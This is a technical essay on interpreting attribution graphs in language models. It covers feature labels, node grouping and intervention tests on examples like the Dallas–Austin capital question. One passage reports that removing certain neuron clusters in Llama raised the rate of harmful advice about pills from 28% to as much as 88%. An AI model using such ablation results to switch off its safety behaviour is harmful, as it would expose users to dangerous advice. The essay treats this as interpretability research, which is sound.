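The Dallas graph helps test whether the model takes two steps or has memorized a similar sentence. If it takes two steps, something in the model must represent Texas, and the model must use it to arrive at "Austin".

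The two-step account requires "Texas" to be a concept that other features can use to look something up. If the "Texas" features were "say Texas" features instead, they would be promoting a wrong answer, and the next arrow, to a feature that promotes "Austin", would be hard to explain.

The account also requires that the "say Austin" feature promote saying "Austin". Texts that mention Dallas and Texas often mention Austin too, so a feature that represents the city might fire on any passage about the state, whether or not the passage calls for a capital. A graph that ended in such a feature would support the claim that the three places are associated, but it would not show the model answering a question. The evidence that the model is answering is that the final feature promotes saying "Austin" and has an arrow leading to it from "say a capital".

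A second graph makes this reading more plausible. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, they found a similar arrangement, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they swapped the California features into the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original chain were a memorized sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason to expect the same arrangement in the Oakland graph.

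Patel and colleagues include a similar requirement in the instructions for the language model that rates their graphs. One of its scores is high if the graph has either a hidden intermediate concept or a chain from an input concept through one or more intermediate concepts to the output. Trivial restatements of a token from the prompt or the output don't count as hidden concepts, so "Texas" qualifies but "say Austin" does not. A graph can score high for a single surprising concept that contributes to the computation, or for a chain of several links in which each step is "a distinct, necessary concept". A judge can tell from the group names whether the concepts are distinct, but not whether they are necessary.

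The number of links in a path is a poor guide to the number of reasoning steps. A link is a reasoning step when the concept changes, as it does from "Dallas" to "Texas". The seven Copenhagen features that per-layer transcoders produced for one prompt form a long path with no change of concept.

### Three letters and one sport

Ameisen and colleagues traced the acronym prompt in their 18-layer research model, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" with probability 0.992. Three paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, labeled "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G". These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output.

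The first links in these paths connect a word to a letter. A "Digital" feature fires on a whole word, but "say D_" uses only the word's first letter. Ameisen and colleagues explain that attention heads carry the word's information to the last position, into a part of the residual stream that the MLPs there amplify. The conversion from word to letter may therefore happen largely in the attention heads along the edge, in which case neither node's label would describe it.

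Further along, each link goes from a partial output to a more complete one. Ameisen and colleagues published the card of a "say DAG" node in layer 16, and its six strongest positive edges all come from other "say" features:

| Source | Layer | Edge to "say DAG" |
|---|---|---|
| say "D_" | 11 | 0.068 |
| say "_A" | 13 | 0.065 |
| say "DA_" | 15 | 0.058 |
| say "_G" | 13 | 0.049 |
| say "_G" | 15 | 0.043 |
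| say "_DA_" | 15 | 0.042 |

Edges directly from the word features are weaker, at 0.032 or less. Two error nodes have edges of 0.040 and 0.036, just below those of the features in the table, so some of the node's input comes from parts of the computation that nobody can label.

The card's largest edge is negative. A layer 1 feature for an "n" at the start of a word has an edge of −0.153 to "say DAG", while a feature with the same label has an edge of +0.045 to the "say DA_" node described earlier. A label that records only what activates this feature doesn't show that it supports one step of the spelling and opposes the next, and a summary of the graph as three paths leaves it out.

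The "say DAG" node isn't a bottleneck either, because "say DA_" sends 0.042 to the output without going through "say DAG". That is almost as much as the 0.046 on the direct edge from "say DAG" to the output.

This graph has more links than the Dallas graph, but in the intermediate steps the model assembles a spelling instead of inferring a fact. The word "say" in the intermediate labels makes this clear. If the labels were just "D", "DA" and "DAG", a reader could easily think the model was reading an acronym that was already in the text.

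In the Michael Jordan graph, by contrast, two paths meet only at the output. The same research model assigns 65% probability to "basketball" after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to "sport" and "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

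A logit has no threshold, so its inputs add up. Suppose the "say a sport" features add 3 to both "basketball" and "football", while the basketball features add 2 to "basketball" and take 1 from "football". "Basketball" ends up 3 ahead, and its whole lead comes from the basketball features. The "say a sport" path has a positive edge to "basketball" and would belong in any account of the prediction, but it explains only why the answer is a sport, not which sport. In the Dallas graph, by contrast, "say a capital" and "Texas" both feed "say Austin", so the two kinds of information are combined before the output.

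Ameisen and colleagues label the box in the middle of the basketball path "basketball discussion". The label suggests that the box detects passages about basketball, and its input side may do that. But its arrows to the logits depend on its output side, so a fuller label would be "basketball discussion, promotes saying basketball over football".

Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one specific to Michael Jordan and one triggered by the word "sport". They report parallel paths on almost every prompt they investigated, so a diagram with a single chain usually shows only one of several paths.

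### Chains that leave out the deciding step

Every link in an attribution graph can be right while the graph fails to explain the answer. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for Claude's answer, "B", contains a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", a direct path from the token "B", and a "say B" feature. These explain how the letter reached the output, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the choice depends on attention patterns that the graph doesn't explain. The team later found three features that seem to fire on correct answers to such questions and that strongly affect the result.

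A newer graph raises a similar problem with a "say X" label. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies how training a model to reason changes its internal features, using small added transcoders called adapters that are meant to capture those changes. In the version used for this graph, an average of only 1.4 adapter features are active on each token. One case study traces a point where the model has proposed the answer 70 and is about to write "Wait" and reconsider.

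The largest contributors to "Wait" are features whose decoder vectors promote words for backtracking. The paper calls them hesitation output features. The other main group is template features, which fire on the tokens that format the prompt. The token "70" makes no meaningful contribution in the graph, so the graph gives no evidence of a third group that detects something wrong with the answer.

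The label "hesitation" suggests that the model writes "Wait" because it doubts its answer. The decoder vectors support only the label "say 'Wait'", and the incoming edges give no evidence that this particular answer activated the features. The model may have learned to write "Wait" at this stage of a response, or it may check the answer through attention patterns, which graphs of this kind usually leave out. The label "say 'Wait'" would make it easier for a reader to notice that the chain has no node for detecting an error.

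### Rules for grouping nodes

The boxes in these diagrams are supernodes, so the arrows depend on how the analyst grouped the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by one of three kinds of similarity, depending on the claim they want to make, and their graphs include examples of each.

The three "Digital" features belong together mainly because they share edges to later nodes. The "say" groups are based on similar logit effects. Their members may fire on unrelated tokens, so grouping by trigger would separate them.

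The features in the Michael Jordan group are more loosely related, through a connection to the name. They include features sensitive to "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that also fire on unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to contribute information about Jordan at the last word of his name. Grouping all of these features together is reasonable if the claim is that information about Jordan leads to basketball, but the group would be useless for studying how the model recognizes him.

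Features therefore count as similar when they share the property that matters on the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph fires on texts about law and government in the state. Lindsey and colleagues treat the legal part as irrelevant here, since the question only needs the state, and note that it could matter a lot on another prompt. The group's label is correct for this graph, but someone who reused it for a question about Texas courts would miss the feature's connection to law.

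Ameisen and colleagues also generally want the nodes in a finished group to promote one another, and they want the nodes' effects on later nodes to have the same sign. Mutual promotion can only be a preference, because edges between features run from earlier layers to later ones. The published card lists all three "Digital" features in layer 1, for example, so none of them can promote another.

The rule about signs matters more, because an arrow between boxes adds up the edges of their members. If one member contributes +0.3 to a later node and another contributes −0.3, the combined edge is zero, and a reader would conclude that the group has no effect. If the contributions are +0.3 and −0.1, the arrow is positive and hides the second member's negative contribution.

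A feature in the Dallas graph shows why excerpts aren't enough to apply this rule. Besides the "say Austin" features, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that fires when "Austin" is the likely next word but strongly lowers that word's score. Grouping features by excerpts alone would put it in the "say Austin" box, since "Austin" tends to come next in the excerpts of both. Its logit effect shows that it belongs in a separate box, labeled "suppress Austin". The team often sees such features in late layers and suspects that they regulate the model's confidence, but is uncertain about their exact role.

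Ameisen and colleagues also tried to group nodes automatically, by clustering them on their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph. No method produced all the kinds of groups they needed, as we would expect if the right grouping depends on the claim being made.

### The objection that the analyst shapes the story

If the right grouping depends on the claim, an analyst can choose a grouping that makes the claim look good. The analyst decides which nodes to include, what kind of similarity groups nodes into each box, where one box ends and the next begins, and which arrows to draw. On the Dallas prompt, the analyst also knows in advance what a sensible chain of reasoning would look like, and could easily find one among hundreds of nodes. *ADAG* objects that all earlier work on circuits relied on this kind of ad hoc human interpretation.

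Anthropic's researchers acknowledge much of this in their papers. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is about math. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and their case studies as a biased sample.

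*ADAG* notes that the studies of Anthropic's models and of Llama found very similar circuits for the capitals question, with the state coming first and its capital second. This replication is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people interpreted all of these graphs by hand and the Llama team already knew Anthropic's result. The groups are also less stable than the overall story. Arora and colleagues sorted Llama's neurons into Anthropic's six groups, but *ADAG*, from the same team, has eight hand-made groups, adding "location" and "say a location". The second step looks more specific if a feature that promotes place names is put in "say a capital" rather than "say a location".

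Lindsey and colleagues mainly reply that the graphs are hypotheses about the model, which they test by changing the activity of the groups and watching the output. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of these changes, so they couldn't reword a label to fit the results. They also published interactive versions of the graphs that let readers open any box and inspect its members. The graphs sometimes contradicted the team's expectations. With a rhyming poem, for instance, they expected the model to improvise the last word but found signs that it had planned ahead. If they could have made any graph support any account, they would presumably have found improvisation.

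Swapping "California" in for "Texas" produced "Sacramento", which would not have happened if "Texas" were an empty label on a random set of features. Such interventions are good evidence that the stories are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence for where the boundaries between boxes belong. Suppose the analyst had put "say a capital" and "say Austin" in one box. Suppressing that box would probably lower the score of "Austin", as the diagram predicts, and so would suppressing "say Austin" alone. Both groupings would pass the test, although only one shows "say a capital" as a separate stage. The same problem arises with a box that mixes features that detect Texas with features that promote saying it.

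Evidence for each link in a long chain is also not enough to establish the whole chain. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the indirect effects a graph predicts, those that pass through several features, may not exist in the underlying model. Evidence that "Dallas" affects "Texas" and that "Texas" affects "say Austin" doesn't by itself show that "Dallas" influences the answer through "Texas", since "Dallas" may act on one part of the "Texas" group while a different part acts on "say Austin". This can happen more easily in a broad group, such as the Michael Jordan group, which includes celebrities and unrelated words. A reader can check for it by looking within the group for individual features that have both the incoming and the outgoing edge.

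## Testing a label by changing the node's activity

A label implies a prediction about what would change if the node were more or less active. Researchers test this prediction with an intervention. They run the model on the prompt, multiply the feature's activation by some factor, and compare the later features and the answer with those of a normal run. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, −1 reverses the sign of its activation, and 2 doubles its activation.

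### What each label predicts

The edges in the graph determine how large the direct effect should be. If a feature contributes A to the input of a later node, multiplying its activation by M should change that input by

change in input = (M − 1) × A

A feature that contributes 2 therefore takes away 2 when a researcher switches it off and 4 when the researcher reverses it.

The label determines what should change when a researcher changes the node's activity. The table gives the predictions for three possible labels on one node in the Dallas graph. In the last column, the researcher suppresses the node and activates its counterpart from a question about California.

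| Label | Effect of suppressing the node | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | "say Austin" weakens, "say a capital" doesn't, and the model may name another capital | Sacramento |
| "say Texas" | The word "Texas" loses support, and "Austin" holds or gains | California |
| "say Austin" | "Austin" loses support, and the "Texas" features stay active | Sacramento |

The swap separates "Texas" from "say Texas", because a feature that only promotes a state's name can't produce the name of its capital. It doesn't separate "Texas" from "say Austin", since the swap should produce "Sacramento" under either label. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to look at the intermediate features. Swapping the detected state should weaken "say Austin" and activate "say Sacramento", while swapping the output features should leave "Texas" unchanged.

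The prediction that suppressing a "say X" feature will leave recognition of the concept intact is a weak test of the label. A transformer computes its layers in order, so a late feature can't affect an earlier one, whatever its label. The prediction can fail only for recognition features in layers after the suppressed feature. Better evidence for the label is that suppressing the feature lowers X's score more than the scores of the other candidate answers.

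### Constrained patching and the choice of layers

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so switching it off means changing several MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues avoid adjusting the feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs, because this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and in the real model the second unit is the layer 3 MLP's response to the first. If someone adds both units during a run, the layer 3 MLP still responds to the first, which makes the total 3 units instead of 2.

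Their alternative is constrained patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the feature's activation a.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer ℓ in the range, compute a patched output from the recorded one: patched output = recorded output + (M − 1) × a × dℓ, where dℓ is what the feature writes to that layer per unit of activation.
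3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let the model compute the layers after the range as usual, with the recorded attention patterns.

Inside the range, a later feature can lose its input, but the MLP output at its layer stays at the value from step 2, so indirect effects appear only after the range ends. This matters most for a detection feature that acts through later "say X" nodes. For example, the "Analytics" features affect "dag" mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Those "say" features can all change their output in response to the loss of "Analytics" only if the range ends before layer 13.

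Suppose, using invented numbers, that an "Analytics" feature writes only to layers before 13, and adds 1 to the "dag" logit directly and 4 through later features. Switching it off can lower the logit by 5 if the range ends at layer 12, but by only 1 if the range runs to the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues predicted the same pattern for the real features, with the effect leveling off before layer 13 and then shrinking as the range grows. They tested this by moving the end of the range one layer at a time. A researcher who tried only the widest range could wrongly conclude that "Analytics" hardly matters.

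For each group they suppressed, Ameisen and colleagues reported the range with the largest effect on the logit. This is reasonable because a bad range can easily hide an effect, but it means the published effects are the largest from several attempts.

An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range and so includes indirect effects there. But it has to encode and decode features repeatedly, so errors accumulate. It is also a less precise test of a single edge, because many other things change at the same time.

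Constrained patching has a different weakness. Some of the predictions it tests can hardly fail. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on the same fixed weights that produced the edge. If the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, the test is certain to agree with the graph, so seeing feature B fall when feature A is suppressed is no evidence for the edge between them. The informative test is whether C, which depends on B, also falls and whether the model's answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

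The same reasoning applies to "say X" labels. If suppressing a feature in one of the last layers makes X less likely, that result mostly repeats what the feature's logit list already showed. The test adds more for a middle-layer feature, whose effect on X has to pass through other features.

### Suppressions and swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups in the Dallas graph one at a time, setting each to a negative multiple of its normal activity.

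| Suppressed group | Groups that weakened | Group that barely changed | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "say a capital" | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" | – |
| "say a capital" | – | – | Words that aren't capitals |

(A dash marks a result that their summary doesn't describe.) The change in the answers is the best evidence for the labels. The model names the wrong capital without "Dallas", as we would expect if that group represents which place the question is about. Without "say a capital", it no longer names a capital. We would have less reason to expect such a specific failure if "say a capital" only detected the question's topic.

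When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This rules out the idea that these groups mainly promote the names of their states. A "California" feature could still promote "Sacramento" directly or only activate features that do, and its logit list could help to show which. The researchers also swapped in places that aren't US states. These swaps worked too, but some needed a stronger injection, and they suggest that the features for such places may fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

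An intervention can also show where in the prompt a feature affects the output. In the rhyming poem, Claude's second line ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated the "green" feature at each token position separately. The final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the line break before the second line. This supports the label "planning to end on green". Intervening only at the last word would have shown no effect.

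### Acronyms, basketball and addition

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed every feature in a group (M = −1) and measured the total activity of the other groups as a share of its original value. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "Say DA_", which fits that label because "DA" takes one letter from each word.

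However, reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely changed the score of "DAG", although both labels predict a drop. The researchers explain the weak result with "say _A" by noting that the group has only one feature, while "say D_" has six, and that much of its effect has to pass through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" did have an effect at a factor of −5. By the formula above, that factor takes away three times as much activity as a factor of −1, because −5 − 1 is three times −1 − 1. A label can therefore be right about the direction of an effect that is too small to notice. The −5 result supports the direction, but it doesn't show that "say _A" is important at its normal activity.

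The Michael Jordan graph has two paths that meet only at the output, so suppressing one path should have little effect on the other. Consistent with this, Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing "basketball discussion" also had a large effect on the answer, which supports including its effect on the output in the label.

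The addition features are a good test of two-part labels. On 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for a final 6 weakened the _6 + _9 features and the later features for sums ending in 5, but not the features for the rough size of the sum. The output changed to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the final 9 instead gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the model doesn't seem to simply replace the suppressed digit with a copy of the other one. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

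Reversing the _6 + _9 features spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers. This fits the label "_6 + _9, says _5", since the model could still estimate the size of the sum but could no longer reliably determine its last digit.

### Removing clusters from Llama

*ADAG* uses a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tests clusters of raw neurons that its method had formed and labeled automatically. Each test switches off one cluster and records the five most likely next tokens. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the unmodified model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

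The table shows the results for three questions. Each cell gives the capital's probability, then the state's. Removing the cluster in the first row changed little, so that row shows roughly the normal probabilities.

| Cluster switched off | Austin / Texas | Sacramento / California | Atlanta / Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| not[factual city answers] | 96.5% / 1.6% | 93.8% / 1.0% | 33.6% / 62.9% |
| capital city first token | at most 0.2% / 93.4% | at most 0.5% / 87.1% | at most 0.2% / 96.5% |
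| capital city initiation | 87.9% / 9.3% | 93.8% / 1.5% | 15.9% / 80.9% |
| The state's own cluster | 52.7% / 3.4% | 89.1% / 0.9% | 5.5% / 75.8% |
| state name bias | 94.1% / 0.5% | 74.2% / 1.7% | 43.6% / 34.0% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% / 1.2% | – | 26.6% / 72.3% |

(The states' own clusters are "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Georgia Savannah".)

Removing the "capital city first token" cluster made the state the top answer on all three questions, though the state was probably already the top answer on the third. This is strong evidence that the cluster promotes saying a capital. Its input description mentions only the word "capital", so a label based on what activates the cluster would have missed this role.

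The result also suggests that the model promotes the word "Texas" while it is computing "Austin". A concept of Texas used only to look up the capital wouldn't make the model output "Texas" when the lookup fails. Something still active after the removal must promote that word over the names of other states.

The loss of "Austin" explains only part of the rise in "Texas". If removing the cluster had lowered only the score of "Austin", the other tokens would have kept their proportions. "Texas" normally has about 1.6 of the 3.5 percentage points that don't go to "Austin", so it would have risen to about 46%. Instead it rose to 93.4%, and "The", normally in third place, fell out of the top five. The cluster therefore seems to lower the score of "Texas" relative to other answers, as well as promoting capitals.

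This doesn't show that the nodes labeled "Texas" are the ones promoting the word. The "state name bias" cluster, which promotes state names in general, could do it by using information about Texas from elsewhere. The test of the "Dallas Texas" cluster gives more direct evidence. Removing it cut "Austin" to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. ("Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", in which case both new answers are capitals, as in Claude.)

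After the intervention, the ratio of "Austin" to "Oklahoma" fell from about 160 to 2.4, a factor of nearly 70. The ratio of "Texas" to "Oklahoma" fell from about 2.7 to 0.15, a factor of 17. Relative to "The", "Austin" fell by a factor of about 9 and "Texas" by a factor of about 2. So the cluster supports both words, but "Austin" more than "Texas". A label such as "Dallas, supports Austin and also the word Texas" would fit these results better than "Texas" or "say Texas" alone. Removing this cluster together with "capital city first token" would be a clearer test. If the 93.4% for "Texas" then disappeared, the "Dallas Texas" neurons would be its likely source.

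*ADAG* concludes that the labels are accurate, but the results in its full tables are more mixed. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as the label predicts, but lowered "Atlanta" on the Atlanta question, even though Atlanta is also a southern capital. Removing "State name bias" corrected a wrong answer on the Atlanta question, as its label predicts, but on the Sacramento question it slightly raised "California" instead of lowering it. The two clusters that promote the start of a capital's name have nearly the same description, but one matters far more than the other. For 22 of the 25 clusters tested on the Austin question, "Austin" stayed between 94.1% and 98.4%, so this test was too weak to confirm or refute most of the labels.

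A second experiment in *ADAG* includes clearer failures. It used a prompt that led Llama to give harmful advice about pills in 28% of unmodified runs. Removing the cluster "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, as its label would suggest. But removing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. A cluster can affect a whole response in ways that its effect on the first token doesn't show.

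### A score for each side

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, one for detecting a concept and one for promoting it. They wanted to know which features are good for steering, which means pushing a model's text toward a concept. They studied features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the residual stream of two Gemma 2 models. Both scores start from a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most.

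The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires:

input score = (number of trigger tokens that are in ℓ) / (number of trigger tokens)

The trigger tokens come from 20 to 100 stored texts per feature. If 41 of 50 trigger tokens are in the list, the score is 0.82.

The output score comes from an intervention on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token from ℓ, r its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

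P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

output score = P with the feature turned up − P without the change

Arad and colleagues turn the feature up by adding ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a rank of 500 reduces P by only 0.2%, so the score is almost exactly the increase in probability for any token with a real chance of coming next.

They scored 100 features in each layer. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between had low scores on both. One layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

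The output score predicted steering well. Without filtering, the steered texts contained about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list on average. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random selections of the same size made no difference. Filtering still helped when Arad and colleagues used only late-layer features, so the score adds information beyond the layer number.

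Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the concept, fluency and following instructions. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these scores with the original AxBench results of 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. Prompting the model scored above 1.07 at both layers.

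The input score is less useful for labeling than its name suggests, because it is high only if the feature promotes the same tokens that trigger it. A feature that detects one concept and promotes another gets a low score, even if it is a perfect detector. The _6 + _9 features would probably score zero if their triggers didn't end in 5. The scores also come from SAEs, which have to reproduce their own input, so their features probably promote their own trigger tokens more often than transcoder features do.

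A low output score needs similar care, because the score tests for a "say X" role that works in any context. A "Texas" feature might have no effect on the output after "In my experience,", where a state capital isn't a likely continuation, and still be essential to the answer "Austin" in another prompt.

A few features scored high on both measures, and most of them promote something other than their main trigger. One fires on "contact" and has several forms of that word at the top of its list, but when Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses". Another has "mission" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model write "statement". These features seem to detect a word and promote one that often follows it, so "on 'contact', says 'lenses'" would be a better label than either half alone.

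### An agent that describes both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such two-part descriptions. Its system, DAFI, is a language model with tools to run an SAE feature on new inputs and change the feature's activity. For each feature, DAFI writes separate descriptions of what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are related. It then tests the descriptions and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. In the paper's example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to turn a mention of cats into affectionate language.

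The input description has to predict where the feature fires and where it doesn't. If A is the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't, the score is 2AB / (A + B). The label "animals" might do badly on A and well on B if the feature fires only on cats.

For the output description, DAFI turns the feature up in a text that activates it and records which tokens gain or lose. The score is

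output score = coverage − penalty

Coverage is the share of the total gain that the description accounts for. The penalty is the size of any losses it wrongly describes as gains, divided by the total gain. Suppose "cute" gains 3, "lovely" gains 2, "table" gains 1 and "fierce" loses 2. "Affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points gained and scores 0.83. A vaguer description that also included "fierce" would incur a penalty of 2/6 and score 0.5.

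A language model also rates the description of the relation from 1 to 5. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing these scores, and their ratings largely agreed with the model's (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78).

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an existing method that describes the tokens whose scores change most. DAFI uses about 150 times as many language-model tokens as that method, so it is better suited to a few important nodes than to a whole graph. Among features with reliable input and output descriptions, the two meanings differed 70.7% of the time. This is a strong argument against one-word labels, especially since SAEs should favor features whose input and output meanings match.

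Arad and colleagues' output score measures how strongly a feature promotes the tokens on its list, while Liu and colleagues use the same term for a measure of whether a description of the feature's effect is correct. A feature with a tiny effect can still have an accurate description. DAFI also uses different prompts, intervening where the feature normally fires, so it can find effects that don't appear after the prompt "In my experience,". Liu and colleagues report that their method picks better features for steering on AxBench than filtering by Arad and colleagues' score.

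### How much the tests can show

Ameisen and colleagues checked how well their graphs predict the results of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly. Influence through all paths also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activation did.

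A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a good guide to which nodes are worth testing. However, the researchers compared absolute values, so the correlation does not measure whether the graph has the direction of an effect right. A label must have the correct direction because that is the difference between "say X" and "suppress X".

Predictions also get worse the more layers they span. The researchers made the same change in the real model and in the patched network behind the graph, and compared the effects at each layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the errors compounded, and the predicted size of the effects could be badly wrong. The direct effects of a late "say X" feature are therefore easier to predict than the effects of an early detection feature that acts through a long chain, although intervening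 on the detection feature would tell us more.

Anthropic's tests keep attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they can't reveal effects that a graph missed because its attention patterns were fixed. If "National" affects the answer to the acronym prompt by directing attention, suppressing its features could appear to do nothing.

The last problem is choosing how strongly to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of factors as somewhat ad hoc. To change an answer, they often had to push features well below zero or activate new ones far above their typical level. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest of the model keeps supporting the original answer.

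A large enough factor can force an output that a feature doesn't normally promote. Suppose a researcher adds s times a decoder vector d to the residual stream x in the last layer. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before computing logits, so only its direction affects them. As s grows, the direction of x + s·d approaches that of d, and the prompt stops affecting the output. The model then outputs the top token on the feature's logit list, even if the feature's normal effect is too weak to change any answer.

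When Arad and colleagues turned up the "primary" feature in an early layer far enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". Someone who saw only this text might label the feature "say school". At a moderate factor, the feature had no clear effect on the text. With the "hair" feature, by contrast, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair at the best setting and only repeated the word "hair" at a higher one.

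The swap that produced "Sacramento" is less open to this objection, even if the injection was strong. Activating a feature that promotes the word "California" should make the model output "California". To output "Sacramento", the model had to use the injected concept of California to find the capital, unless the injected features promoted "Sacramento" directly.

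## What goes wrong when a label records only one side

A wrong label changes how readers interpret an attribution graph, even though the nodes, edges and weights stay the same. Most readers of a published graph won't run their own interventions to check the label. The errors are easiest to see in a graph that readers already know how to interpret correctly.

### The Dallas graph with one wrong label

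The two versions below are invented. Each keeps the whole graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and changes one label. The wrong labels are based on real Gemma-2-2B cards, and the observations that show they are wrong come mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The versions therefore illustrate mistakes someone could make, not errors found in a published graph.

In the first version, the labeler reads only activating contexts. The "say a capital" node fires on words such as "in", "under" and "the" before place names, so the labeler calls it "prepositions before places". A reader who wants to know how the model found "Austin" will skip this node as grammar, which leaves a simple chain:

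"Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"

With the correct label, the graph supports the conclusion that the model uses the request for a capital to choose among the things it associates with Texas. The wrong label makes it look as though the model only associates Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, so a reader might expect it to answer "Austin" even when asked for the state's largest city.

The capitals in the card's logit list would expose the error. So would an intervention like the one on Claude, because switching off a preposition detector shouldn't stop the model from naming capitals. Even the unlabeled edges hint at it, because the "capital" features feed strongly into a node that supposedly detects prepositions. But a reader who has dismissed the node as grammar has little reason to open its card or look at its edges, and so can easily miss the error.

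In the second version, the labeler looks only at output effects. The "Texas" feature promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan", so the labeler calls it "say Texas". The graph now seems to contain two candidate answers, "say Texas" and "say Austin", and a reader would naturally conclude that the model promoted both and that "Austin" won. If "Texas" is only a losing answer and not an intermediate concept, the model must have gone straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", perhaps by recalling a similar sentence.

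This error shows up as a positive edge from "say Texas" to "say Austin", because a feature that promotes saying "Texas" shouldn't also support a competing answer. The California swap is stronger evidence that the label is wrong, since Claude answered "Sacramento" rather than "California".

The wrong explanation may still be partly true, since Llama does seem to promote the word "Texas" while working out the capital. The mistake is concluding from the logit list that the node does nothing else.

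### Intermediate steps that aren't there, and steps that go missing

A labeler who expects a particular step can choose a label that makes the graph appear to show it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the color of a banana is yellow. The model answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". They expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated color. Someone with that expectation could find a feature in the first question's graph that fires on "yellow" and label it "the banana's color". The label would fit the excerpts, and the graph would then appear to show the expected step.

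But "yellow" is already in that question, so a yellow feature may only be detecting the word. The question about red is a better test because it never mentions yellow. If the model works out the color before comparing, a yellow feature should be active there too. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model computes the color first. Instead, one set of attention heads responds when the stated color fits a banana, and another when it clashes. The result was similar for "18+5=23?", where the model seems to detect that 23 and 18 differ by 5 without first calculating the sum.

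A concept that appears in the graph only when it also appears in the prompt is a sign of an invented step. "Texas" passes this test on the Dallas question because it appears in the graph but not in the prompt.

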